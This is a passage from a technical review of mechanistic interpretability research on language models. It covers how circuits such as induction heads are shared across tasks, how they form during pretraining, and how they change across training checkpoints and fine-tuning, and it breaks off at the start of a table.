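Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse did not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This criticism applies to Lan and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, which compared the ablated heads with random ones. It applies less well to Merullo and colleagues, who compared their two circuits with those for two unrelated tasks and found much less overlap.

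The two papers also counted different components. Merullo and colleagues selected attention heads and left every MLP block running, whereas most of the components common to Li and Subramani's tasks were MLP blocks. A model could use the same MLP blocks for every task and still have heads that serve only tasks with a similar structure. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) supports this with evidence that similar tasks share many of the heads that represent which task a prompt specifies, while unrelated tasks often use different ones. On average, 73% of these heads stayed the same when the researchers changed the style of the prompt.

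But some attention heads do behave like general-purpose components. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested the greater-than task on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating eight previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, while ablating five heads selected for the task lowered it by 4.6 points. The comparison is uneven because the sets differ in size, and ablating the five selected heads reduced the right answer's lead slightly more. Still, the previous-token heads, which do nothing specific to numbers, mattered about as much as the heads selected for the task.

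This kind of ablation can't show what a shared component does. If a mover head copies names in one task and colours in another, zeroing it will damage performance on both, and the head will look unspecific. The same will happen if the head performs two unrelated functions, perhaps because of superposition. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* cautions that a reused head often produces different outputs for different tasks. Li and Subramani's results therefore undermine inferring a shared algorithm from shared components, but they don't rule one out.

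This criticism applies least to experiments that changed a component and predicted a particular result on another task. Merullo and colleagues predicted that the inhibition heads would redirect the mover heads, and Lindsey and colleagues predicted a new final digit. Both cover only a few cases, and Lindsey and colleagues chose theirs partly because the method had worked on them. These experiments are good evidence that some procedures are shared, but they don't show how common this is.

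Li and Subramani had assumed that different tasks should have distinct circuits, but they raise the possibility that a lack of specificity is not a defect, because training may favour operations that work in many contexts. In-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, probably depends on applying the same ways of retrieving and linking information to material the model has never seen. If so, reuse would be part of how models generalise, and the shared components would be worth studying in their own right. Testing this would require checking whether models with more reuse also do better on new tasks, which Li and Subramani leave open.

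### Changing one behaviour without changing others

Overlap between circuits is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a single behaviour, whether or not the shared components carry out the same procedure. Some editing methods alter a fact by changing a particular weight matrix. If many tasks depend on that matrix, the edit may affect them too. Li and Subramani cite earlier findings that editing methods often have unintended effects, and that locating where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it.

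Neuron and feature circuits are better targets for deleting an ability, but ablating them also damages other abilities. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron or feature circuit removed all the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating a different task's circuit still removed 26 to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. The deletion might also be incomplete, since the recurring neurons are only a small part of what the model uses on any one example.

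Marks and colleagues had more success in their gender experiment because they chose which features to ablate by their meaning as well as their place in the circuit. Li and Subramani also note that their results apply less directly to methods that adjust a direction in the model's activations, which leave the rest of a shared component's output unchanged.

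## How circuits form during next-token pretraining

Li and Subramani's suggestion that training favours widely useful operations leaves open how training produces organised operations in the first place. Pretraining lowers one number, the model's average loss in predicting the next token:

loss = −(average over all positions of log p(the token that actually came next))

The formula for the next-token loss has no term for attention heads, copying or a division of labour between layers. Yet trained models contain mechanisms made of several parts that work together, and the same models lacked these mechanisms when their weights were random. Researchers can show this by looking for the parts at successive checkpoints. Some also claim that a mechanism forms because it lowers the loss, and that broader abilities then depend on it. To test those claims, researchers need experiments that change the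 model or its training.

### How small updates can build several parts

At each training step, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "ley" a probability of 0.2 after the second "Durs", the gradient is −0.8, and the update raises the logit of "ley". At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01, so updates become very small once predictions are good.

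Backpropagation, which calculates gradients, passes this signal back to every weight that affected the logit. Suppose a head happens to attend slightly to the earlier "ley", and its output raises the logit of whatever it attends to. The update strengthens both tendencies. An adjustment that helps with any repeated word is useful in far more texts than one that helps only with "ley", so general copying can build up from many small steps.

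The parts of an induction circuit depend on one another, however. The later head can match the current token only if an earlier head has left a trace of the previous token, and a good match is useless if the head doesn't copy what it finds. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate the consequence with a toy problem in which three parts affect the loss only through their product. With a single number for each part and a target product of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

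rate of change of a = bc(1 − abc)

If all three parts start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times higher. The table shows all three parts growing together from 0.1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Time | Value of each part | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

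The loss barely changes for half of this period, then falls by 90% in the last 1.4 units. From the loss alone, the mechanism would seem to have appeared suddenly, although every part grew continuously. With b and c fixed at 1, a grows fastest at the start, so there is no plateau, and it reaches 0.9 after only 2.2 units.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026), an independent researcher, makes a stronger version of this argument, proposing that the last parts of a circuit must form together and that having all but one of them gives no benefit. In small transformers trained on artificial tasks where an incomplete circuit doesn't help, a three-part circuit took a median of 4,550 steps to form from scratch, and a five-part circuit with two parts already in place took 5,412. The time depended mainly on the number of missing parts rather than the total number in the circuit.

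Dong also ablated single parts of circuits for seven abilities in Pythia models of three sizes. A median of 17% of the ability remained, whereas Dong would expect 50 to 83% if each part were useful by itself. This is good evidence that the finished circuits need all their parts, but weaker evidence about how they formed, because a part can be useful by itself early in training and become indispensable to a circuit later.

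The previous-token head seems to be such a part. Dong found that it regularly appears before the induction head, and accepts that parts with a use of their own form early, so only the final step is abrupt. In five Pythia models, induction appeared after about 1.24 times as many training steps as the previous-token head. This ratio predicted when induction would appear in six other Pythia models with a median error of 5%. Five of those six were trained on deduplicated data but were otherwise similar to the models used to find the ratio. A model from the separate OLMo family also had almost exactly the same ratio.

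### The founding study of induction heads

Most research on circuit formation builds on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They followed 34 transformers through training. Some were attention-only models with one to six layers, and others had the same depths but included MLP blocks. A full-scale series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a last group computed keys in a modified way.

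The researchers wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. If the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. Many people use the term more narrowly, to mean the ability to pick up a task from examples.

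In-context learning improved abruptly in every series, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before this window, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss measured with the natural logarithm) easier to predict than the 50th. Afterwards the difference stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. For the large models, the window came 1 or 2% of the way through training.

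The researchers also tested each checkpoint for induction heads, using repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads appeared in the same window. The training loss had a visible bump there, the only point where its decline did not steadily slow. Because the loss averages over a huge number of tokens, a change must affect many predictions to be visible.

Most of the predictions that changed were ones an induction head would affect. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. Both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley", so the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which an overall gain in ability would not explain.

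Olsson and colleagues did not treat timing as proof of cause. Induction heads need one layer to use the output of another, and models may learn to combine layers in many ways at about the same time. Induction heads and in-context learning could then improve together even if other mechanisms caused much of the improvement in in-context learning. A constant score after the window also doesn't rule out later changes in the mechanisms. The loss on the 50th token keeps falling, so the model may need new mechanisms to maintain the same gap.

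The large models also provide little information about timing, because the researchers had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each, with the number of training steps doubling between them. Most of these models had successive checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. The simultaneous rise is much more convincing in the small models, which had 200 checkpoints each.

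The public checkpoints of Pythia-14M gave only a hint of when the model learned induction patterns, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a new training run with a checkpoint every 100 steps. In this run, induction scores began to rise just before repeated groups of tokens began to influence one another more strongly. The order of the training data and the hardware both differed from the original, so the new run shows in more detail how such a model can develop, but not what happened between the original model's checkpoints.

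### What the architecture permits

The one-layer models in the founding study never formed induction heads, had no bump in the loss, and never gained much in-context learning. This is expected, since keys in a single layer can't reflect the previous token. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways, so the comparison alone isn't strong evidence.

Olsson and colleagues therefore removed this one obstacle. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before:

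new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If s is close to 0, the key at "ley" is almost entirely the key for "Durs". A head can then match the second "Durs" with that key directly, without using an earlier layer. These are called "smeared keys".

With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the abrupt change and developed in-context learning. Two-layer models did so earlier than ordinary two-layer models with the same training. The learning rate schedule can't explain why the change came earlier in two-layer models, because it was the same with and without smeared keys. It was a possible confounder because the small models' learning rate was still rising at 1.5 billion tokens, within the period when the change usually occurred.

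The result shows that lack of access to the previous token limited the small models. Smeared keys make the previous token available to every head, so mechanisms other than induction heads may also benefit. The change makes less difference to larger models because they already have several layers.

A model can also produce the same behaviour in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where the residual stream contains information about each token's position. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then adjusts its query to attend one position later.

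### Which evidence was causal

The strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning came from removing (ablating) attention heads one at a time at many checkpoints of the small models, more than 50,000 ablations in total. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. No such ablations were done on the full-scale models.

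| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and known mechanism |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

The second claim is weaker for models with MLP blocks, because in-context learning in those models may depend on combinations of heads and blocks. Ablating a head disrupts every combination it belongs to, so the resulting damage doesn't isolate the head's own contribution.

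For large models, the evidence that in-context learning depends on induction comes partly from a few striking heads. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to corresponding words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented labelling task. These examples show that induction can extend beyond literal copying, but not how much in-context learning depends on it in a model of that size.

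Ablation can show that in-context learning depends on a head at a given checkpoint, but not why training produced the head. To study why, researchers have intervened during training.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to label handwritten characters using the context. Each sequence contained two characters, each followed by its label, and then a new copy of one of them. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could not solve the task by memorising them. It first learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which is right half the time, and its accuracy stayed at that level for a long time. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

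To find out which parts caused the delay, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they supplied the ideal result of one computation from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. The experiment corresponds to fixing b and c in the toy problem. They used clamping with a single induction head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
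|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Where the previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's whole output | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| That output and the matching | Copying | Smooth fall |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
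| The previous-token head's output and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting parts cause the abrupt change: passing on the previous token, matching the query with the right key, and copying the label. The change disappeared only when the network had a single part left to learn. Earlier work had focused on the first two parts because copying seemed easy.

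Changing the data supported this division between matching and copying. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, so the circuit formed later. More labels slowed copying but did not affect matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, but they did not test this.

Clamping is better evidence about causes than a series of checkpoints, because the researchers changed one part and observed how the others developed. But the task they used is much simpler than predicting text. In ordinary text, a model can lower its loss by learning common words and phrases, and only some predictions benefit from looking back at earlier text. Whether an induction circuit forms therefore also depends on how often it helps predict the training data.

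### Repetition in the training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to the texts that helped them form. Influence functions, a standard statistical tool, estimate how a measured quantity would change if one training example counted for more. The researchers applied them to a score for a particular head:

influence = −(gradient of the loss on the text)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the head's score)

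H describes the curvature of the loss around the current weights, and the calculation includes only the weights of the head being studied. A text is influential if training on it would change these weights in a way that changes the head's score.

The influence score is only an estimate, so Chen, Luo and Pan tested it by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made induction heads form later or temporarily weakened them. Duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random texts had little effect. The same pattern held for previous-token heads.

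Many of the most influential texts would look like rubbish to a human reader, including XML files with repeated tags, LaTeX, database records and the string "Aczg" repeated many times. Such texts help a model learn induction because the next token is easy to predict from an earlier part of the same text but hard to predict from general knowledge of language.

However, no small set of texts was essential. Influential texts were spread evenly through training, and those from one period worked about as well in another. Models without their most influential texts eventually reached similar induction scores. The heads continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts during the critical period. They conclude that the circuit develops through steady accumulation, and that highly repetitive texts speed this up.

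Dong reports a threshold instead, from experiments that mixed passages of repeated tokens into plain text. In a 70-million-parameter model, induction never formed in 12 runs where these passages made up 26% of the mix or less, but it formed in four out of five runs at 28%. At 20%, it did not form even when larger batches gave the model eight times as many tokens per step.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Dong's threshold concerns repetition's share of the text. Ignoring a random 95% of texts reduces the amount of repetition the model learns from but leaves that share about the same. Removing only the most influential texts does reduce the share, but perhaps not by enough to cross a threshold.

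Dong claims only that the general pattern carries over to ordinary pretraining. The exact percentages can't, since Pythia models form induction heads on their usual data without any added passages. The threshold was also lower in larger models, falling to about 17% at 410 million parameters. In small artificial tasks, it depended on what else the model had to learn. Diluting the useful examples with 24 other copying skills slowed formation and eventually prevented it, while diluting with random tokens made no difference because they offer nothing to learn.

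The timing of the repetition also matters. Dong trained a 70-million-parameter model on plain text before switching to a mix with many repeated passages. With no delay, induction formed in about 500 steps. After 600 steps of plain text, it took about 1,100 steps, and after 3,600, it did not form within a further 4,400. Resetting the query and key weights restored the model's ability to form induction in all six runs, while resetting the value and output weights never did. This suggests that the heads' attention had become fixed elsewhere.

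None of these experiments separates the amount of repetition from burstiness, the tendency of an item to reappear soon after it appears. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the distribution of the training data affects whether and when in-context learning emerges. An induction head can use a repeated name only if both appearances fit in the model's context window, so the spacing of repetitions could matter as much as their number.

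### Choosing data to speed up formation

If repetitive structure is what raises induction scores, artificial text with that structure should raise them too. Chen, Luo and Pan took the 2,000 most influential texts for the smallest Pythia model and had a language model turn their patterns into programs, which they used to generate new examples. Adding these examples raised induction scores by 10 to 16% in all four models, measured at the end of the critical period. In the 160-million-parameter model, examples based on the smallest model's texts raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while examples based on its own texts raised it to 0.521.

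When the researchers duplicated or removed influential texts, in-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads. They present this as direct causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning. It is better evidence than shared timing, because a deliberate change affected both the heads and in-context learning. But the researchers changed the text, not the heads, and repetitive text might improve in-context learning in other ways. They acknowledge that such confounders are possible.

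In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether forming the induction circuit earlier has lasting benefits. They divided the circuit into much the same three steps as Singh and colleagues. The link to the previous token formed early regardless of the order of the data, so they focused on the matching step. For the first 1.2 billion tokens of training, they used selected texts, starting with examples that exercise the whole circuit and then moving to examples that mainly exercise matching.

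In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters that received selected texts early in training, matching formed earlier than in a model trained on texts in the ordinary order. Its advantage in predicting new text also lasted long after the selected texts ended. It needed 82 billion tokens to match what the ordinary model achieved after 100 billion. The selected order also did better in three independent runs of 3 billion tokens each.

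These results show that early data can have lasting effects. It is less clear that the induction circuit is responsible, because the selected texts may have taught the model other things. In a 160-million-parameter model that received the same texts in different orders, the best order improved predictions on mathematics and code but not on web pages. However, texts that were influential while matching was forming worked better than texts that were influential after it had formed, which is evidence that the circuit is responsible. It also means that the texts that help a mechanism form aren't always the ones that use it most.

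### The order of parts in OLMo-2

Almost all of these experiments concern induction, mostly in models with well under a billion parameters. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* follows a larger mechanism, which a model uses to label sentences based on examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain several complaints, each followed by the word "bar", and several compliments, each followed by "foo", then end with a new complaint for the model to label. In the trained models the study examined most closely, some attention heads record each sentence's class at the position of the label that follows it. Other heads then find the labels whose recorded class matches that of the new sentence and copy them.

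These models also have a signal for whether any label has appeared twice in the prompt. If none has, the heads that would retrieve a label attend mainly to the first token, and the model tends not to answer. The researchers looked for three resulting behaviours in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint, 21 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint, 42 billion tokens |
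| Withholding a label when none repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Retrieving a label by class | Never appears | Appears by 630 billion tokens |

The study concludes that the parts form in a fixed order, with copying first, withholding second and retrieval by class last. This order makes sense, since a signal that controls copying is useless until the model can copy. But neither model's checkpoints show the whole sequence. Only the 1B model's checkpoints show withholding forming after copying, and that model never learns to retrieve by class. In the 7B model, both copying and withholding are already present at the first checkpoint, so it's unclear which formed first.

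The evidence is also thin because it comes from only six checkpoints of the smaller model and five of the larger, each tested with 30 prompts of each kind. In the 1B model, the share of prompts without a repeated label that still received one fell from at least 60% at the first three checkpoints to at most 17% at the last three, a drop too large to be due to sampling error. The retrieval result for the 7B model is less certain, with an accuracy of 67% at 630 billion tokens. Pythia-1.4B could not do the task at any of its six checkpoints, so it provided no independent check.

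The researchers also trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial version of the task, which gave them more control. When retrieving a label was always correct, the model learned to retrieve in all six runs but never developed the signal that controls retrieval. They then changed the training data so that retrieval was unreliable unless a label had repeated. The model learned this version in four of five runs and developed the signal in all four. In two runs, artificially reducing the signal made the model much less confident when a label had repeated. Increasing the signal also had an effect in two runs, making the model more confident when no label had repeated. Which of the two changes worked varied from run to run.

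This experiment comes closest to showing why a particular part of a circuit forms. Every run used the same architecture and the same objective of predicting the label, but the controlling signal appeared only when indiscriminate copying increased the loss. Such copying presumably also increases the loss on ordinary text, since most of it contains no labelled examples to copy from. Nobody has yet pretrained a language model on data where indiscriminate copying does not increase the loss to see whether the signal still forms.

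## Whether a circuit stays the same once it has formed

Induction heads appear within the first few per cent of pretraining. Training then continues for hundreds of billions of tokens, and every step adjusts the weights, so different heads and neurons could come to produce the same behaviour. "The circuit for this task" could then mean a procedure that various parts of the model can carry out, a particular set of parts, or only the set that produces the behaviour at one point in training. Most published circuits come from a model's last checkpoint, so they may not apply to the same model earlier in training or after further training.

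### The same steps with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four simple tasks through the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's pretraining. The tasks were indirect objects, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each checkpoint of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

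Models rarely got much worse at a task once they had learned it, but the heads involved changed. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series, lost this function near the end of training, just as a head six layers deeper gained it.

To find out whether the procedure had changed too, the researchers worked out how the finished models identify indirect objects. The steps largely match those in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The researchers then measured how much each step mattered:

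importance of a step = (effect of ablating the heads in that step) / (effect of ablating every component that could influence the next step)

Suppose that ablating what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers reduces the right answer's lead by 1.8, and ablating what all earlier components send to the name movers reduces it by 3.0. The S-inhibition step's importance is then 1.8/3.0, or 60%. Tigges and colleagues calculated such ratios throughout training, using whichever heads filled the role at each checkpoint. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

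This is good evidence that a procedure can stay the same when the heads that carry it out change. But the researchers tested this on only one task, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied procedures. The ratios also don't show changes in whatever makes up the remaining 30 to 50% of an effect. Whether two procedures count as the same also depends on how much detail is used to describe them. Pythia-160M, for example, has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, unlike the larger models, but Tigges and colleagues treat this as a small difference within the same general algorithm.

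Circuits in larger models tended to keep more of their components from one checkpoint to the next. Even so, the number of components could fluctuate considerably, and the circuit for pronouns sometimes changed a lot late in training.

### Agreement after step 2,000

Yao and colleagues examined subject-verb agreement in more detail, looking at neurons as well as heads. They followed one training run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M, each of the ten with a different random seed. In their main test, a phrase separates the subject from the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". A model had to rank the right verb above the wrong one both in this case and when "guard" was changed to "guards".

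After 512 of the 143,000 training steps, no model was right on even 2% of the pairs, because the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, they had learned subject-verb agreement. Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of pairs and the median Pythia-410M run on 96.9%. These figures had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%, by the end of training.

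To track the circuit's size, Yao and colleagues used RelP to rank the neurons at the subject's position, then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons were needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. The table shows this count for Pythia-1B and four of the ten smaller models.

| Run | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
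| Pythia-410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In all eleven runs, the circuit had fewer neurons at the end than at step 2,000, usually far fewer. In six of the ten smaller models, it shrank or stayed about the same size throughout. In the other four and in Pythia-1B, it grew again after reaching a low point. Small differences in size mean little, because the researchers tested only circuits whose sizes were powers of two and estimated the values in between.

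In two special cases, seeds 3 and 4, the training loss jumped suddenly, at about step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4, and the circuits grew at the same time. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it, and only one of the 35 neurons in its circuit at step 50,000 was still there at the end. Seed 3 kept its ability, so a test of behaviour alone would not have shown that none of the 12 neurons in its circuit at step 50,000 was among the final 30.

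In most runs, much more of the circuit stayed the same. In Pythia-1B, 18 of the 21 neurons in the circuit at step 18,000 were also in the final circuit. The circuit's attention heads changed more. The next table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency. "L13 H7" means head 7 in layer 13, counting from 0.

| Head in Pythia-1B | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 143,000 |
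|---|---|---|---|---|
| L15 H7 | 49% | 43% | 25% | 4% |
| L15 H2 | 31% | 18% | 15% | 14% |
| L13 H7 | Under 4% | 22% | 41% | 67% |

In six of the ten Pythia-410M runs, the most important head at step 2,000 was no longer the most important at the end of training, and in all ten runs at least one of the three most important heads had changed. Studying Pythia-1B at step 2,000 would have revealed almost nothing about the head that matters most in the finished model.

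Yao and colleagues also traced which head each neuron acted through. They changed a neuron's activation and measured the effect, then repeated the change while holding one head's input from that neuron's position at its original value. Any effect that disappeared had passed through that head. Early in training, the important neurons acted mainly through L15 H7, but by the end most acted through L13 H7. This shift could have happened without much change in the neurons, because a different head could start using a signal already in the residual stream.

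Layer 15 is the last in Pythia-1B, so no later layer can process what its heads retrieve. Two layers can still process what a head in layer 13 retrieves, which may make the newer route more useful. But this can't be a general rule, because the leading head moved to a later layer in two of the smaller models and to an earlier one in three. Yao and colleagues leave the cause open, but they hypothesize that an early circuit forms partly by chance from features that already help with agreement, then serves as a scaffold for a sparser one.

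### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a much smaller circuit by hand, consisting of L13 H7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject's position, where they respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. L13 H7 carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Only three of those eight increase the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating the other five, which reduce it, increased that preference by 25%.

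The circuit scored 78% on necessity and 83% on sufficiency. The head together with all the MLP neurons that the researchers considered scored 83% and 88%, with about 6,000 times as many neurons. The circuit is therefore very sparse, but most of its score comes from the head, which scored 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency by itself. A single direction in the head's output did about as well as the whole head.

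The researchers also excluded the first MLP block from these scores, because ablating it at the subject's position damaged predictions generally. They suspect that this block may be where the model determines whether the noun is plural. If so, the circuit would explain how information about number reaches the verb, but not where that information comes from.

The researchers used a good deal of judgement in selecting the neurons. Many of the candidates came from RelP, and the researchers added a few by hand based on another method. They then removed the three of the 21 candidates that mattered least. They say the circuit may not be the smallest or best possible. It is also incomplete, since L15 H2 and neurons at the preposition carry information about number too.

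The circuit still worked on sentences that weren't used to select it. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, and it did about as well with new nouns and verbs. But sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suggest that the last group of neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase. Activations from very short sentences, such as "The guard", also had a weaker effect when the researchers transplanted them into longer ones. So even at a single checkpoint, this is only partly a general circuit for agreement.

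### Induction heads that join and leave

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for similar changes in induction in three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. Xu tested every head at up to ten checkpoints per model, using sequences of random tokens in which a token A is followed by a token B and later appears again. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to B at least 50 times as much as to a typical other position.

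Two-thirds of the final induction heads already qualified as induction heads when the models were 0.3 to 2% of the way through training. Yet the first set of heads to qualify and the final set had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33. Both results can hold because the first measure ignores early heads that later stop qualifying, while Jaccard overlap counts them.

The overlap exaggerates how much the circuits changed, because the final circuits have only three or four heads and a single head makes a big difference. A circuit that grew from one head to three would have an overlap of 1/3 without losing any heads. In OLMo, heads joined later and none dropped out, but the other two models lost strong heads. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads attended to B 165 and 156 times as much as the baseline, but only 3 times and 1 times as much by the end.

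Xu then ablated these heads to test whether they still affected accuracy. In Pythia, ablating the heads that later dropped out reduced accuracy on the random-token task by 10.2 percentage points early in training but had almost no effect at the end. By then they had become attention sinks, which mostly attend to the first token. In OLMoE, one former induction head had become a duplicate-token head, and ablating it still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points. Ablating another head, which had never passed the induction test, reduced accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The finished models got only 4 to 5% of these predictions right, so the losses are proportionally large but hard to measure precisely.

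The test therefore misses some heads that induction depends on, so an overlap of a third is better evidence of a change in attention patterns than of a change in the working circuit. The results for OLMoE also don't show whether the procedure stayed the same. The standard induction circuit has no duplicate-token head, but the variant that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2 would use one. Xu regards duplicate detection as part of induction but did not test whether OLMoE switched from one variant to the other.

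These findings come from one author's screening method and a single training run of each model, but they agree with the changes in heads that Tigges and Yao found. They also agree with Li and Subramani's observation that OLMo-2's components became less consistent across examples as training continued.

### Gradual change behind a flat loss

A much simpler network shows how a circuit can develop without any visible change in behaviour. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts getting new examples right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

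The network learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. For inputs a and b, its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20 and the right answer, 7, the expression in brackets is 113. All five angles are then whole turns, each cosine is 1, and with equal weights the score is 5. For the answer 8, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. The five waves reinforce one another only at the right answer.

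Because the researchers knew the final procedure, they could look for its beginnings in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss, measured with only these five frequencies kept in the output, falls as the procedure becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss, measured on training examples with the five frequencies removed, rises as the network comes to depend on them instead of on memorised answers.

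| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Ordinary training and test loss | What the two measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises and doesn't use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall as the circuit forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Restricted loss keeps falling while the memorised solution disappears |

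A new circuit was forming for 8,000 epochs, but neither the training loss nor the test loss showed it. Test performance improved only during the clean-up, when the circuit was already in place and the remaining memorisation stopped interfering with it. Nanda and colleagues attribute much of this to weight decay, a common training rule that repeatedly shrinks all weights slightly and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks never grokked.

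Yao and colleagues point out the resemblance to their agreement circuits, which also became sparser while accuracy hardly changed. But their models were already right about new sentences at step 2,000, whereas the adding network still failed on new pairs while its circuit was forming. Yao and colleagues also didn't test whether weight decay made the agreement circuits shrink. And grokking depends on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough examples, they saw no delay between learning the training examples and learning new ones. The adding network shows that a circuit can change gradually while the loss stays flat, but it doesn't explain the changes in Pythia.

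### Fine-tuning an existing circuit

After pretraining a chatbot, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers before releasing it. They often also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to answers with a high reward. These later stages could build new circuits or adjust old ones.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Each prompt said what was in each of seven boxes (for example, "The apple is in Box F"), then asked what was in one of them. In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that was as accurate as the full model. They tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, leaving all MLP blocks running.

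| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
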